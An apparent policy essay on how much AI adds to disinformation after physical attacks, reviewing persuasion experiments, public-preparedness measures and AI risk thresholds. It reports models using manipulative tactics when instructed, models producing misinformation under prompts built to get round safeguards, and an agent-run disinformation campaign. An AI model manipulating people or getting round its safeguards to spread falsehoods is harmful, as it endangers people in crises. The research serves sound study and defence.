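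In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) went further by making a new forecast each month and comparing it with hospital data from several parts of the United States. This is a fairer test than fitting a curve afterwards, but forecasting the next month of an epidemic is easier than predicting a new epidemic. They also inferred people's behaviour from the hospital data instead of observing it.

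None of these tests involved false information. To predict what a false story would add to an outbreak, a modeller would need to know R and how many people the story would persuade to change their behaviour. Epidemiologists can usually make a rough estimate of R within weeks, but the modeller would still have to estimate the number of people persuaded mostly from experiments that measured intentions.

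## Would AI persuasion measured in the laboratory carry over to a crisis?

Several large experiments show that chatbots can change people's opinions and get them to sign petitions or give away small sums of money. Modellers can draw on these results to estimate what AI would add to a false story, but the participants were in no danger, and researchers paid them to read what the AI wrote. Somebody who has just heard an explosion may read only one sentence on a phone before deciding whether to run.

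### How persuasive is AI?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 people. Further training and similar adjustments after a model's initial training raised its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, which would turn a shift of 8 points into one of about 12. Better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual and using a larger model had smaller effects. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

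*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. They were not told which it was. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had been paid to research the issues for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI models by about 12.9, compared with a non-political chat.

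AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

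This suggests that AI would have much less of an advantage in the short messages that attackers have mostly used. A text saying that the cash machines have stopped working contains only one claim, and a person can write it as well as a model can.

### Opinions, intentions and actions

In another experiment in the same series, participants chatted with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21p and the fundraisers by 7p. The experiment measured a real action, but one that cost participants at most £1.

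*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on studies of 14,779 British adults. Many of them talked for about seven minutes with an AI that urged them to sign a real petition. They counted as signing only if they went to another website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

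The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was close to zero in both studies. With only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, a moderate correlation is still possible, but these results are a good reason not to use changes of opinion to predict behaviour.

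The AI also prompted action mainly among people who already supported the cause. If that holds in a crisis, an operation would do most of its harm by getting people to act on views they already held, such as refusing a vaccine they distrusted, rather than by changing minds.

Google DeepMind's researchers measured opinions, stated intentions and spending in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had the company's Gemini 3 Pro model argue for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. The studies therefore come close to measuring what AI adds to a message that people could have written without it. The table shows where AI had a detectable advantage over the cards:

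| Subject | Opinion | Stated willingness to act | Giving up money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Health | Mixed | No | No |

Health is the subject closest to a decision about an antidote, and AI did worst there. When the model had a goal but no instruction to manipulate, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening opinions that people already held. The model's safety training may have made it dull on health, and the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users. An attacker might use a model without that safety training, so I don't find the health result reassuring.

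In the policy studies, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The extra manipulation had no detectable effect on the outcomes. Appeals to fear were associated with less change of opinion, though the model may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting. Nobody in these studies was in danger, so appeals to fear may work differently after an attack.

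The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. This fading wouldn't matter for some attacks, since a false belief about an antidote, for example, only has to last until it is too late to take it.

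### From a conversation to a crowd

Researchers supply the audience in an experiment, but an attacker has to reach people and hold their attention before they have made up their minds. The attacker's message then competes with what officials, reporters and neighbours are saying. For the operation to succeed, some of the people who believe the message also have to act on it, and keep believing it for as long as the action takes.

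Suppose an attacker spreads a false story in a region of 10 million people. The story reaches 2% of them (200,000) and persuades 5% of those it reaches (10,000), and 20% of those persuaded (2,000) act on it. The table shows what happens when AI changes one part of the operation at a time. All of the figures are invented.

| Operation | Reached | Persuaded | Acting | AI's increment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
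| Written and run by hand | 200,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | – |
| AI makes the posts half as persuasive again | 200,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| AI also chats with one in 20 of those reached, and persuades 15% of them | 200,000 | 11,000 | 2,200 | 200 |
| AI triples the number of people reached | 600,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

The third case is closest to the experiments, and it adds the fewest people because few of those reached will sit through a conversation. The second case probably overstates AI's effect, because AI had little advantage over debaters in short messages. If an official denial halved the share of people persuaded, the hand-run operation would get 1,000 people to act and the one with better posts would get 1,500, so AI would add 500 people instead of 1,000.

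The third case also shows that a chatbot may be useful to an attacker less for its skill than for the number of people it replaces. Holding 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes each would take about 2,300 hours of human work, enough to fill an eight-hour shift for nearly 300 people. Few groups could find that many fluent writers on the day of an attack, but an AI system can hold the conversations simultaneously.

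Simple multiplication can overstate the harm. A story that reaches three times as many people may reach many who live too far away to act on it. And if 2,000 people do act, fewer may be harmed, since most of those who refuse an antidote, for example, may never have needed it.

### What would a crisis change?

A crisis could make some of these steps easier for the attacker. People know little about nerve agents or power grid failures, and some evidence suggests that AI is more persuasive when people know little about the subject. In the contest with human persuaders, AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is small, and the issues were ordinary British policies. Urgency could also help the attacker by leaving people less time to check claims.

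People may also ask a chatbot what is going on. After a knife attack on a train in eastern England in November 2025, AI-made pictures of the attack spread online. Full Fact found that xAI's chatbot Grok and the AI summaries in Google Lens presented these fake pictures as real (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*). The pictures roughly matched what witnesses described, so the mistake probably did little harm. It could have been serious if they had shown a second attacker running into a nearby street.

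Other features of a crisis would work against the attacker. Official warnings, news reports and neighbours would all compete with the attacker's message, while participants in the experiments usually heard from one persuader at a time. Participants in the DeepMind studies couldn't leave the browser window to check what they had read, whereas people in Kyiv and Hawaii looked for confirmation almost immediately when they received false alerts. The experiments also compared AI with human persuaders who were strangers, and people may trust a sister or a family doctor far more.

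Persuasion also takes time, which a crisis may not allow. Ukraine's air force denied the false radiation warning in November 2026 after 15 minutes, barely longer than a typical 14-minute conversation with a chatbot. A refusal campaign that runs for weeks before or after a release would give a chatbot much more time to persuade people.

### Persuasion or fabrication?

Besides persuading people, AI can help an attacker fabricate evidence, impersonate someone people trust, produce material within minutes of an event, and run many accounts that seem to agree with each other. The hoax that stopped the trains at Lancaster used a picture of a broken bridge, which contained no argument, so we would learn little about it from testing how well a model argues.

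Past incidents relied mostly on these other abilities, often without AI. The Lancaster and Pentagon pictures were fabrications, probably made with AI, and the Zelensky deepfake was an impersonation. The hackers who took over AP's Twitter account and the alert apps had no obvious need for AI, and neither did the senders of the bomb hoaxes. Speed mattered at Southport, but nobody has shown that AI produced the invented name.

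There is no evidence in any of these cases that an AI persuaded anyone in a conversation. But such conversations would take place in private messages, where reporters and fact-checkers can't see them, so they could have gone unreported. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations have begun to use AI for two-way text conversations.

Imagined attacks also tend to involve fabrication. In a scenario by the security researcher Eleonore Pauwels, AI helps to fake a biological attack with deepfaked officials and forged scientific reports and samples, and frightened people overwhelm the health services. These are plausible worries for a specialist, but we can't learn from the scenario how many people would believe the forgeries.

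### AI-made falsehoods outside the laboratory

The best recent field evidence comes from Britain. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 confirmed or suspected cases of AI-created or AI-altered material that Full Fact checked between January 2025 and March 2026. Most impersonated somebody or fabricated an event, and 15 concerned accidents, disasters or emergencies. Confirmed or suspected AI material accounted for 24% of all Full Fact's checks in that period, compared with 8% a year earlier, though some of that rise could reflect better detection.

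The researchers judged that 46 of the items had real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential. In 24 of those cases, too few people believed the claim. In 19 the subject was unimportant, and in 17 the item was only slightly inaccurate. In the remaining six, believers had no means or motive to act. For instance, many of the people fooled by a fake video of Hurricane Melissa lived nowhere near its path. Twenty-two items had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential to cause harm.

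One AI-made picture did add to the suffering after a real attack. In December 2025, after the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia, people shared a picture of a man resembling Arsen Ostrovsky, who had been injured in the attack, smiling while a woman put fake blood on his face. Replies included antisemitic abuse, threats against Ostrovsky and accusations that he had staged the incident. Some people might have accused him of faking his injuries anyway, but the picture gave them apparent proof.

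"Potential" here reflects fact-checkers' judgement rather than observed injury. They judged belief partly from the replies to each post, and people who reply may be unlike those who scroll past. Full Fact also chooses claims that seem worth checking, so we can't conclude that 41% of all AI-made falsehoods are dangerous. Its checks unequivocally identified AI's involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases. The study is good evidence that AI-made falsehoods have become common and that many have little effect, but it doesn't show how much harm would have occurred without AI.

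Attackers will have little trouble finding a model that produces such material. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, measured how often eight models gave misinformation in response to prompts designed to get round their safeguards. The rate was 5.75% for Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet, 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 71.25% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for an open model without its safety training. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But low rates in some models offer little protection while attackers can choose others with high rates. The rates also don't show whether anybody would believe the misinformation.

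### Is reach still the bottleneck?

Several of the researchers who measured AI's persuasiveness think finding an audience matters more than how persuasive the AI is. In the petition experiments, the eight strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people to engage with it. The paper on human experts similarly argues that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than its effect on each of them, and that platforms can require users to prove who they are. The Facebook study of vaccine links, in which few users saw the flagged falsehoods, fits this view.

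Others think AI is removing the obstacle. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and users of X bring them into public arguments. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia argue that teams of AI agents can find a vulnerable community, invent characters to join it and adjust their messages as they go, with hardly any human help. In their walkthrough of a seven-day campaign against a heart medicine, they claim that it reached more than 85,000 people, that 347 of them (about 0.4%) repeated its talking points and that searches for "natural heart supplements" rose by 35%. But they don't explain how these figures were measured or whether the people were real.

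I think reach is still the tighter limit for an attacker who needs to influence a whole city. Chatbots have a huge audience, but the companies that run them control them. An outsider can't dictate ChatGPT's answers about an antidote, though a false report might make them wrong. Agents save an operator labour, but their posts still compete with hundreds of others for people's attention.

Reach matters much less if the attacker needs to fool only a few people, such as a railway manager who can stop the trains. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a report that an AI-made video about an invented coup in France led an African leader to contact Emmanuel Macron. A convincing fake could do a lot of damage this way without changing public opinion. The companies that own chatbots, or anyone who broke into their systems, would also already have an audience.

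### How could an experiment measure AI's increment?

Researchers can't lie to people who are in real danger, but they could run the test in an invented emergency. The DeepMind studies show how to limit the harm. Akbulut and colleagues made up the investment funds, supplements and charities, so a false claim about one of them couldn't put anyone off a real product. Afterwards they explained the deception to participants in a video and in writing, and required them to take a quiz to check that they had understood.

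Volunteers could play residents of an imaginary town after a chemical leak, with 15 minutes to decide whether to stay, leave or take an imaginary antidote. They would earn a bonus for choosing safely. All of them would get official alerts, see what other players were doing, and be able to look things up. The researchers would then divide them at random into three groups:

- One group receives no hostile messages.
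- Another receives messages from a human team trying to mislead them.
- The last receives messages from an equally skilled team with the same hours and budget, plus AI.

The difference in bad decisions between the first two groups is what the operation adds without AI, and the difference between the last two is what AI adds. The team could also include groups where it uses AI only for writing, only for pictures or only for sending more messages, to learn which ability accounts for AI's effect.

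The experiment would need roughly 23,000 people, with about 7,700 in each of its three groups. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the invented example, where 1% of the people reached by the hand-run operation acted, compared with 1.5% when AI improved the posts. The contest with debaters and fundraisers had less than a third as many participants, while the 2025 experiments had more than three times as many.

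A town could also use an evacuation drill to test real behaviour without deceiving anyone. It could send some residents an accurate invitation written by its staff and others an equally accurate one written with AI, then compare how many from each group turn up. However, persuading people to attend a drill differs from persuading them to refuse an antidote, and neither test would reproduce real fear. Both would also guarantee that the messages arrived, so researchers would still have to estimate how many people hostile messages would reach, using data on hostile accounts in actual emergencies.

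## What reduces the public harm that follows an attack?

Governments can't stop every hostile message from reaching people, so some try to prepare the public in advance. Their plans mostly make sense, but there is little evidence on whether the plans change what people do in an attack. The evidence is better for particular measures, such as clear instructions, though most of it comes from drills, surveys and online experiments.

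### What Sweden tells its residents

Sweden is one of the few countries with a government agency for "psychological defence", meaning a society's shared ability to detect and resist hostile foreign information influence. The Psychological Defence Agency (MPF in Swedish) opened in 2022. In July 2026, the defence ministry (Försvarsdepartementet) set out the country's first national strategy on the subject, *Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar*. It covers work against foreign influence, the population's will to defend the country, ways of getting news and official information to people in wartime, and international cooperation. The ministry assumes that influence operations can amplify other attacks. It wants MPF and the national cybersecurity centre to work together continuously, so that cyberattacks and the messages around them have less effect on the public.

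In late 2024, Sweden sent its five million households a brochure on crisis and war (Desmarais, 2024). Much of the brochure, *In case of crisis or war* by the civil contingencies agency (MSB, 2024), covers the first hours. When the general warning siren sounds, people should go indoors, shut the windows, switch off the ventilation and listen to the radio channel P4. If they hear an air-raid warning, they should take cover at once. After a terrorist attack, they should run or hide, call the emergency number only if they need help, and not pass on unverified information. People can call a separate number, 113 13, for information (Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency, *About the warning- and information systems*). A second number might have reduced the surge of emergency calls in Dallas in 2017, if people had remembered it.

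Everyone in Sweden aged 16 to 70 also has a duty to serve if war comes, which for most of them means going to work as usual. The brochure says that Sweden "will never surrender" if attacked, and that "any suggestion to the contrary is false". This lets the government deny a fake call to surrender, like the Zelensky deepfake, years before anyone sends it. It can do this because it has already decided not to surrender. It can't promise in advance that no batch of an antidote will be contaminated, so it would still have to answer a rumour about medicine when one spread.

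### Three days or a week?

Finland organises its preparations around "comprehensive security", in which the authorities, businesses, voluntary organisations and citizens share responsibility for maintaining society's vital functions, including psychological resilience. Finns who hear the general alarm should go indoors, close up the house, turn on the radio and stay off the phone. Companies that run essential services should have plans to keep operating. The state keeps emergency stocks and asks households to be able to manage alone for 72 hours.

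The European Commission adopted the same figure in its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, after a report by the former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö. Sweden asks people to be able to manage for a week. People who can look after themselves at the start leave rescuers free to help those who can't.

Household supplies could also prevent hoarding. Suppose the shops in a city of 100,000 households hold three days' food for everyone, or 300,000 household-days, and after an attack every household without a week's supply tries to buy one. If nobody had prepared, they would try to buy 700,000 household-days of food. If 60% already had a week's supply, the other 40,000 households would try to buy 280,000, which the shops could just supply. Officials therefore need to give the advice early, because first telling people to stock up during a crisis may start the rush. MSB sensibly suggests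 adding one or two items to each normal shopping trip.

That is only arithmetic, though. No attack has yet shown whether households with full cupboards really do stay out of the shops.

### Clear instructions and separate channels

Some of the best evidence on warnings comes from an underground station in Newcastle, England. Proulx and Sime (1991) evacuated it five times, using a different warning each time. With only an alarm bell, many passengers carried on as before, and the station was still not clear after more than 14 minutes. When staff watched the passengers on cameras and told them over loudspeakers what was happening and where to go, everyone was out in under six minutes. Nobody panicked when told the truth, although officials who withhold warnings tend to fear that people will. Each method was tried only once, so differences between the crowds could explain some of the gap, but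 probably not most of it.

Explaining the reason for an instruction also seems to help. Carter and colleagues (2014) put 111 volunteers through decontamination showers as if after a chemical release. One group heard practical instructions and an explanation of how the shower would protect their health, another heard only the instructions, and a third wasn't told enough to know what to do. The first group moved through fastest and showed the fewest signs of confusion or refusal. The researchers observed what people did instead of asking what they would do, but the volunteers knew they were safe, so the study can't show how frightened people would behave.

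Officials sometimes avoid admitting uncertainty because they expect to lose trust. In experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a range around a number reduced trust only slightly. An official who says that between 20 and 40 people are ill therefore risks losing little trust, and won't have to retract an exact figure that turns out to be wrong.

The Joint Research Centre gives much of the credit for countering Russian disinformation in Ukraine to Zelensky's constant and visible communication. He did answer the deepfake quickly. But Ukrainians could also see the invasion for themselves, and nobody has estimated how much his broadcasts added.

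Having several warning channels helps people check a message, provided that the channels are separate. When hackers took over Ukraine's Air Alert app, the silence of Kyiv's sirens was a useful clue, but the loudspeakers around Lviv gave no clue because they were not separate from the app. Sweden uses sirens, radio, television, apps, text messages and a newer system that sends an alarm to every compatible phone in an area. Anyone who plans to use these channels to check each other should find out which ones an intruder could reach through a single login.

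Small inconsistencies in official guidance can also matter to someone deciding whether a siren is genuine. MSB's brochure lists the Swedish air-raid signal as one minute long, while the agency's website lists it as two. The right response in either case is to take cover.

### Warning people about a lie before they hear it

In the weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion, the American and British governments published intelligence about what Russia might do. On 3 February, US officials said Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with staged explosions and actors playing mourners. When separatist leaders in the Donbas released "emergency" evacuation appeals on 18 February, journalists soon found from the files' metadata that the appeals had been recorded two days earlier. The American and British warnings may have encouraged the journalists to check the files.

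The warnings didn't stop Russia from invading. They probably made its pretexts less believable abroad, but so did the sight of its tanks heading for Kyiv, and we can't separate the two effects. Warning people in advance also requires good intelligence about a particular story. If a government predicts a fake that never appears, it has spread the story itself, and people may be less willing to listen to its next warning.

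People can learn to recognise manipulation without knowing in advance which false story they will meet. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short videos about five common techniques, including scapegoating, false choices between two options, and emotional language. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at spotting the techniques. The researchers then showed the videos as advertisements on YouTube and gave more than 22,000 users a one-question test, usually within a day. Those who had seen a video did about 5% better than those who hadn't.

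This is a small effect, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply. The more serious problem is that many of the messages in past attacks used none of these techniques. A text saying that the cash machines have stopped working, for example, isn't emotional and blames nobody. The training should be more useful against a rumour like the one in Tokyo in 1923, which blamed a minority for fires. It could do some harm if it taught people to distrust urgent language, because genuine missile warnings are urgent too.

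### Can a chatbot correct a false belief?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, then had an AI model argue against their reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average compared with people who discussed something else, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fall of that size would take someone from 80 to about 64 on a scale of 0 to 100, still more convinced than not. Roughly a quarter of participants dropped below the midpoint.

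Later work by the same group supports the result and suggests that people are persuaded by the facts. The conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. But in a 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues told a model to argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them, and it was about equally effective either way. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theories. A corrective conversation afterwards also undid the effect of its arguments for them.

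Correcting false claims after an attack would be much harder than correcting them about the moon landing. The model can draw on decades of evidence about the moon landing, but an hour after an explosion nobody may know what caused it. The participants were also paid to stay and talk. A chatbot run by a health service could still be valuable in the days after a release, when thousands of people want to ask whether their symptoms matter and the phone lines are full. It would need to be updated as soon as the official advice changed, and to tell users when it can't answer.

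### How much does trust matter?

Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared COVID-19 infections in 177 countries up to September 2021. Countries with more trust in government and more trust between people had fewer infections. Scores on standard measures of pandemic preparedness varied widely but didn't predict infections. If the link between trust and infections is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%. Doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40%.

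Much depends on whether the link with trust is causal. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have honest officials and decent sick pay, and the researchers could adjust for only some of the differences between countries. Trust might also result from competent government, in which case a campaign to raise trust without improving government would achieve little. Denmark's level of trust took generations to build, so even if the link is causal, a minister could do little to raise trust this year.

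Trust also helps only when the trusted source is right. Sean Hannity was wrong about COVID-19 in early 2020, and the Japanese Home Ministry was wrong when it reported attacks by Koreans after the 1923 earthquake.

### What exercises have found

An exercise that covers both a technical failure and the public announcement about it can find gaps that the technical and communications teams would each miss alone. When Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert in 2018, it had no cancellation message ready. A rehearsal that included correcting a false alert would have revealed this. In Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, teams defend networks while also handling the media.

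In September 2026, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) announced that it had found an information operation using a network of 1,200 accounts on X. TVN24's *Władze ostrzegają przed rosyjską ingerencją w wybory* reports that the agency discovered the network during a test of the central bank's digital resilience. The accounts had produced 50,000 posts, comments and shares since the start of 2025, or about 42 each, which may have been too few to influence many people.

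Most programmes report their activity rather than its effects. According to the *Årsredovisning 2025* (2026) of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), the agency reached about 18,000 people through training, lectures and similar work that year, and 435 took part in courses and exercises. It helped organisations respond to hostile messages about 20 times. Participants found the exercises relevant, and MPF rated its own results "good", a grade it can award for doing at least as well as in earlier years. We can't tell from these results whether a trained municipality would correct a rumour faster than an untrained one.

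Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) could test fairly cheaply whether its regional exercises help counties issue accurate public statements sooner. The exercises have so far covered half of the country's counties. MPF could still choose the order of the remaining counties by lot, send the same mock incident to those that have trained and those still waiting, and time each county's first accurate public statement.

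### Could the defence do harm?

Constant warnings about false information may make people doubt true information too. Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures reduced belief in both false and true claims. This matters because most of what people hear is true. Suppose each person hears 100 messages in an emergency, 5 of them false, and a campaign makes people 10 percentage points more likely to reject each false message and 2 points more likely to reject each true one. On average, each person would reject 0.5 more false messages and 1.9 more true ones.

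Such warning campaigns may also frighten people. The head of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) said before the September 2026 election that half of Swedes feared outside interference. Their fear may be realistic, since hostile networks were active, and one poll cannot show how much of it came from the warnings.

Government messaging meant to maintain public morale could become propaganda. Under the Swedish strategy, the Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) supplies the government with overarching messages to strengthen the will to defend the country, although the ministry admits that research is unclear about what produces that will. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, called a similar pledge in the previous brochure "vintage Cold War discourse" and criticized the brochure for giving too little security context.

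Sweden's main safeguard is that its Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) deals with foreign influence and not with Swedes' own opinions, as the agency's *Our mission* explains. This limit is sensible but hard to apply in the first hours of an attack. Weeks after Europe's bomb hoaxes began, nobody had established who sent them. Waiting for proof of a foreign sender will make an agency's response late, but acting without proof may lead it to treat a frightened resident's post as enemy activity. It would be safer to correct a false claim at once and investigate who sent it later.

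### The same operation in two cities

If defences work at all, the harm an information operation adds to an attack depends partly on the society it hits. Suppose a false message would send 300 unharmed people to hospital in each of two cities, and AI would double that to 600. Hospitals in the first city can see 1,000 extra patients without delaying anyone's treatment, while hospitals in the second can see 400. The message would delay treatment only in the second city, and only with AI, because the hospitals there would then get 200 more patients than they can see without delays.

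The message, the model and the number of people persuaded are the same in both cities. A researcher who tested only the first city would conclude that AI adds no harm, but would blame AI for all of the harm after testing only the second. Anyone estimating how much harm AI adds therefore needs to state their assumptions about spare capacity, speed of correction and level of trust, and to give results for more than one kind of place.

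## Should AI risk thresholds count the harm done by public reaction?

AI developers and lawmakers use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards, to decide which models need the most care. The rules mostly refer to deaths or losses without specifying whether a person crushed in a crowd fleeing a gas attack counts the same as someone poisoned by the gas. Most of the rules would probably cover both deaths if AI had helped with the attack itself. They are much less suited to cases where an attacker makes a bomb without AI and uses AI only to spread rumours afterwards.

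### What developers count

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of people's interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so the threshold covers only the harm that AI adds to a hostile operation. The company introduced the threshold in September 2025, and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described it as building on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still describes the threshold as exploratory.

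This wording doesn't exclude deaths from public reaction. But Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe", so outsiders can't tell whether 100 additional deaths would qualify. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the think tank GovAI, similarly criticizes the company for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm in the case of biological and chemical weapons.

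The threshold refers to interactions with the model, so on a literal reading it leaves out most of the fabrication and impersonation in past incidents. Someone who asks a chatbot about an antidote is interacting with it, but a railway manager who sees an AI-made picture of a broken bridge is not. Google DeepMind argues against very costly security for such models, partly because it expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That expectation is reasonable for an election campaign, but less so for the first hours after a chemical release.

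OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does give figures, defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition doesn't require the harm to be direct, and "economic damage" would normally include lost business. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve.

An earlier version of the framework listed persuasion among the risks that OpenAI tracked, along with cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed it. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

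- Plausible: there is a believable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow the capability closely.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale in the definition.
- Net new: nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent or repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't say which criteria they failed. Persuasion on its own probably fits the last two criteria least well, since people have always run propaganda campaigns and a false belief can often be corrected. When persuasion is paired with an attack, the harm does meet the last criterion, because a correction the following week can't help somebody who has already died after refusing an antidote. The pairing does little to make the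 risk "measurable". It also does little to make it "net new", because a person could have written the same rumour.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue. Investigations can catch an operator who works for months, but a rumour campaign timed to an attack may end before an investigation starts.

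These rules may change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was building, for reasons related to hacking rather than persuasion. The company was still using the framework's ratings on 5 November, when it rated a new model "Critical" in cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

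OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal purposes, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The company sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach". It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

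The risk definitions in the same document offer another way to count reaction harm. OpenAI defines the weapons risk to include "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved" in the release and use of a weapon, and defines the cyber risk similarly. A model that helps an attacker scare people away from treatment increases the impact of a biological attack. But the tiers only describe technical abilities, such as troubleshooting laboratory work or finding security flaws, so a model could be very good at increasing an attack's impact and still be in the lowest tier.

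Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has focused on chemical and biological weapons and on AI's ability to do AI research. In the 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but made no commitment because it considered the subject too poorly understood.

### What the laws count

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Someone trampled while running from a gas attack would probably count, because the law doesn't require the gas itself to injure them. If the gas killed 40 people and another 12 were trampled to death, the total of 52 would exceed the threshold.

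However, the law also requires the model to have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition doesn't cover an attacker who makes a bomb without AI and then has a chatbot write false warnings, however many deaths the warnings cause. It is also doubtful that lost sales count as property damage, so a ruined tourist season might not bring an attack closer to the $1 billion threshold.

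New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". That wording could have covered more financial losses than California's does. The act made a developer responsible for harm done by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the other person's conduct was foreseeable and preventable. Later amendments brought the law close to California's definition.

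The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats manipulation more seriously, listing harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. It describes this risk as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. A false report that led a minister to order a needless evacuation would fit that description. The Code doesn't set a threshold for deaths and leaves developers to define their own risk tiers.

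It also asks developers to consider whether one risk could trigger others. Of all these rules, this comes closest to covering a paired attack. But developers prepare scenarios for each risk separately, so a company could complete one on biological weapons and another on manipulation without considering what would happen if somebody used both on the same day.

### How governments score fear

National risk assessments have included the public's reaction for years. Dutch analysts score each scenario on several criteria, including deaths, costs, disruption of daily life, and social and psychological impact. To score social and psychological impact, they consider how unfamiliar the hazard is, whether people would blame the authorities, and whether people would know how to protect themselves. Each level on the scale for deaths starts at ten times as many deaths as the level below.

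The British government's National Risk Register scores impacts from 1 to 5. An event that kills 201 to 1,000 people scores 4 for deaths, and one that kills more scores 5. There is a separate score for public outrage and changes in behaviour. Older editions counted only deaths "directly attributable" to the emergency, which would have excluded many deaths from public reaction.

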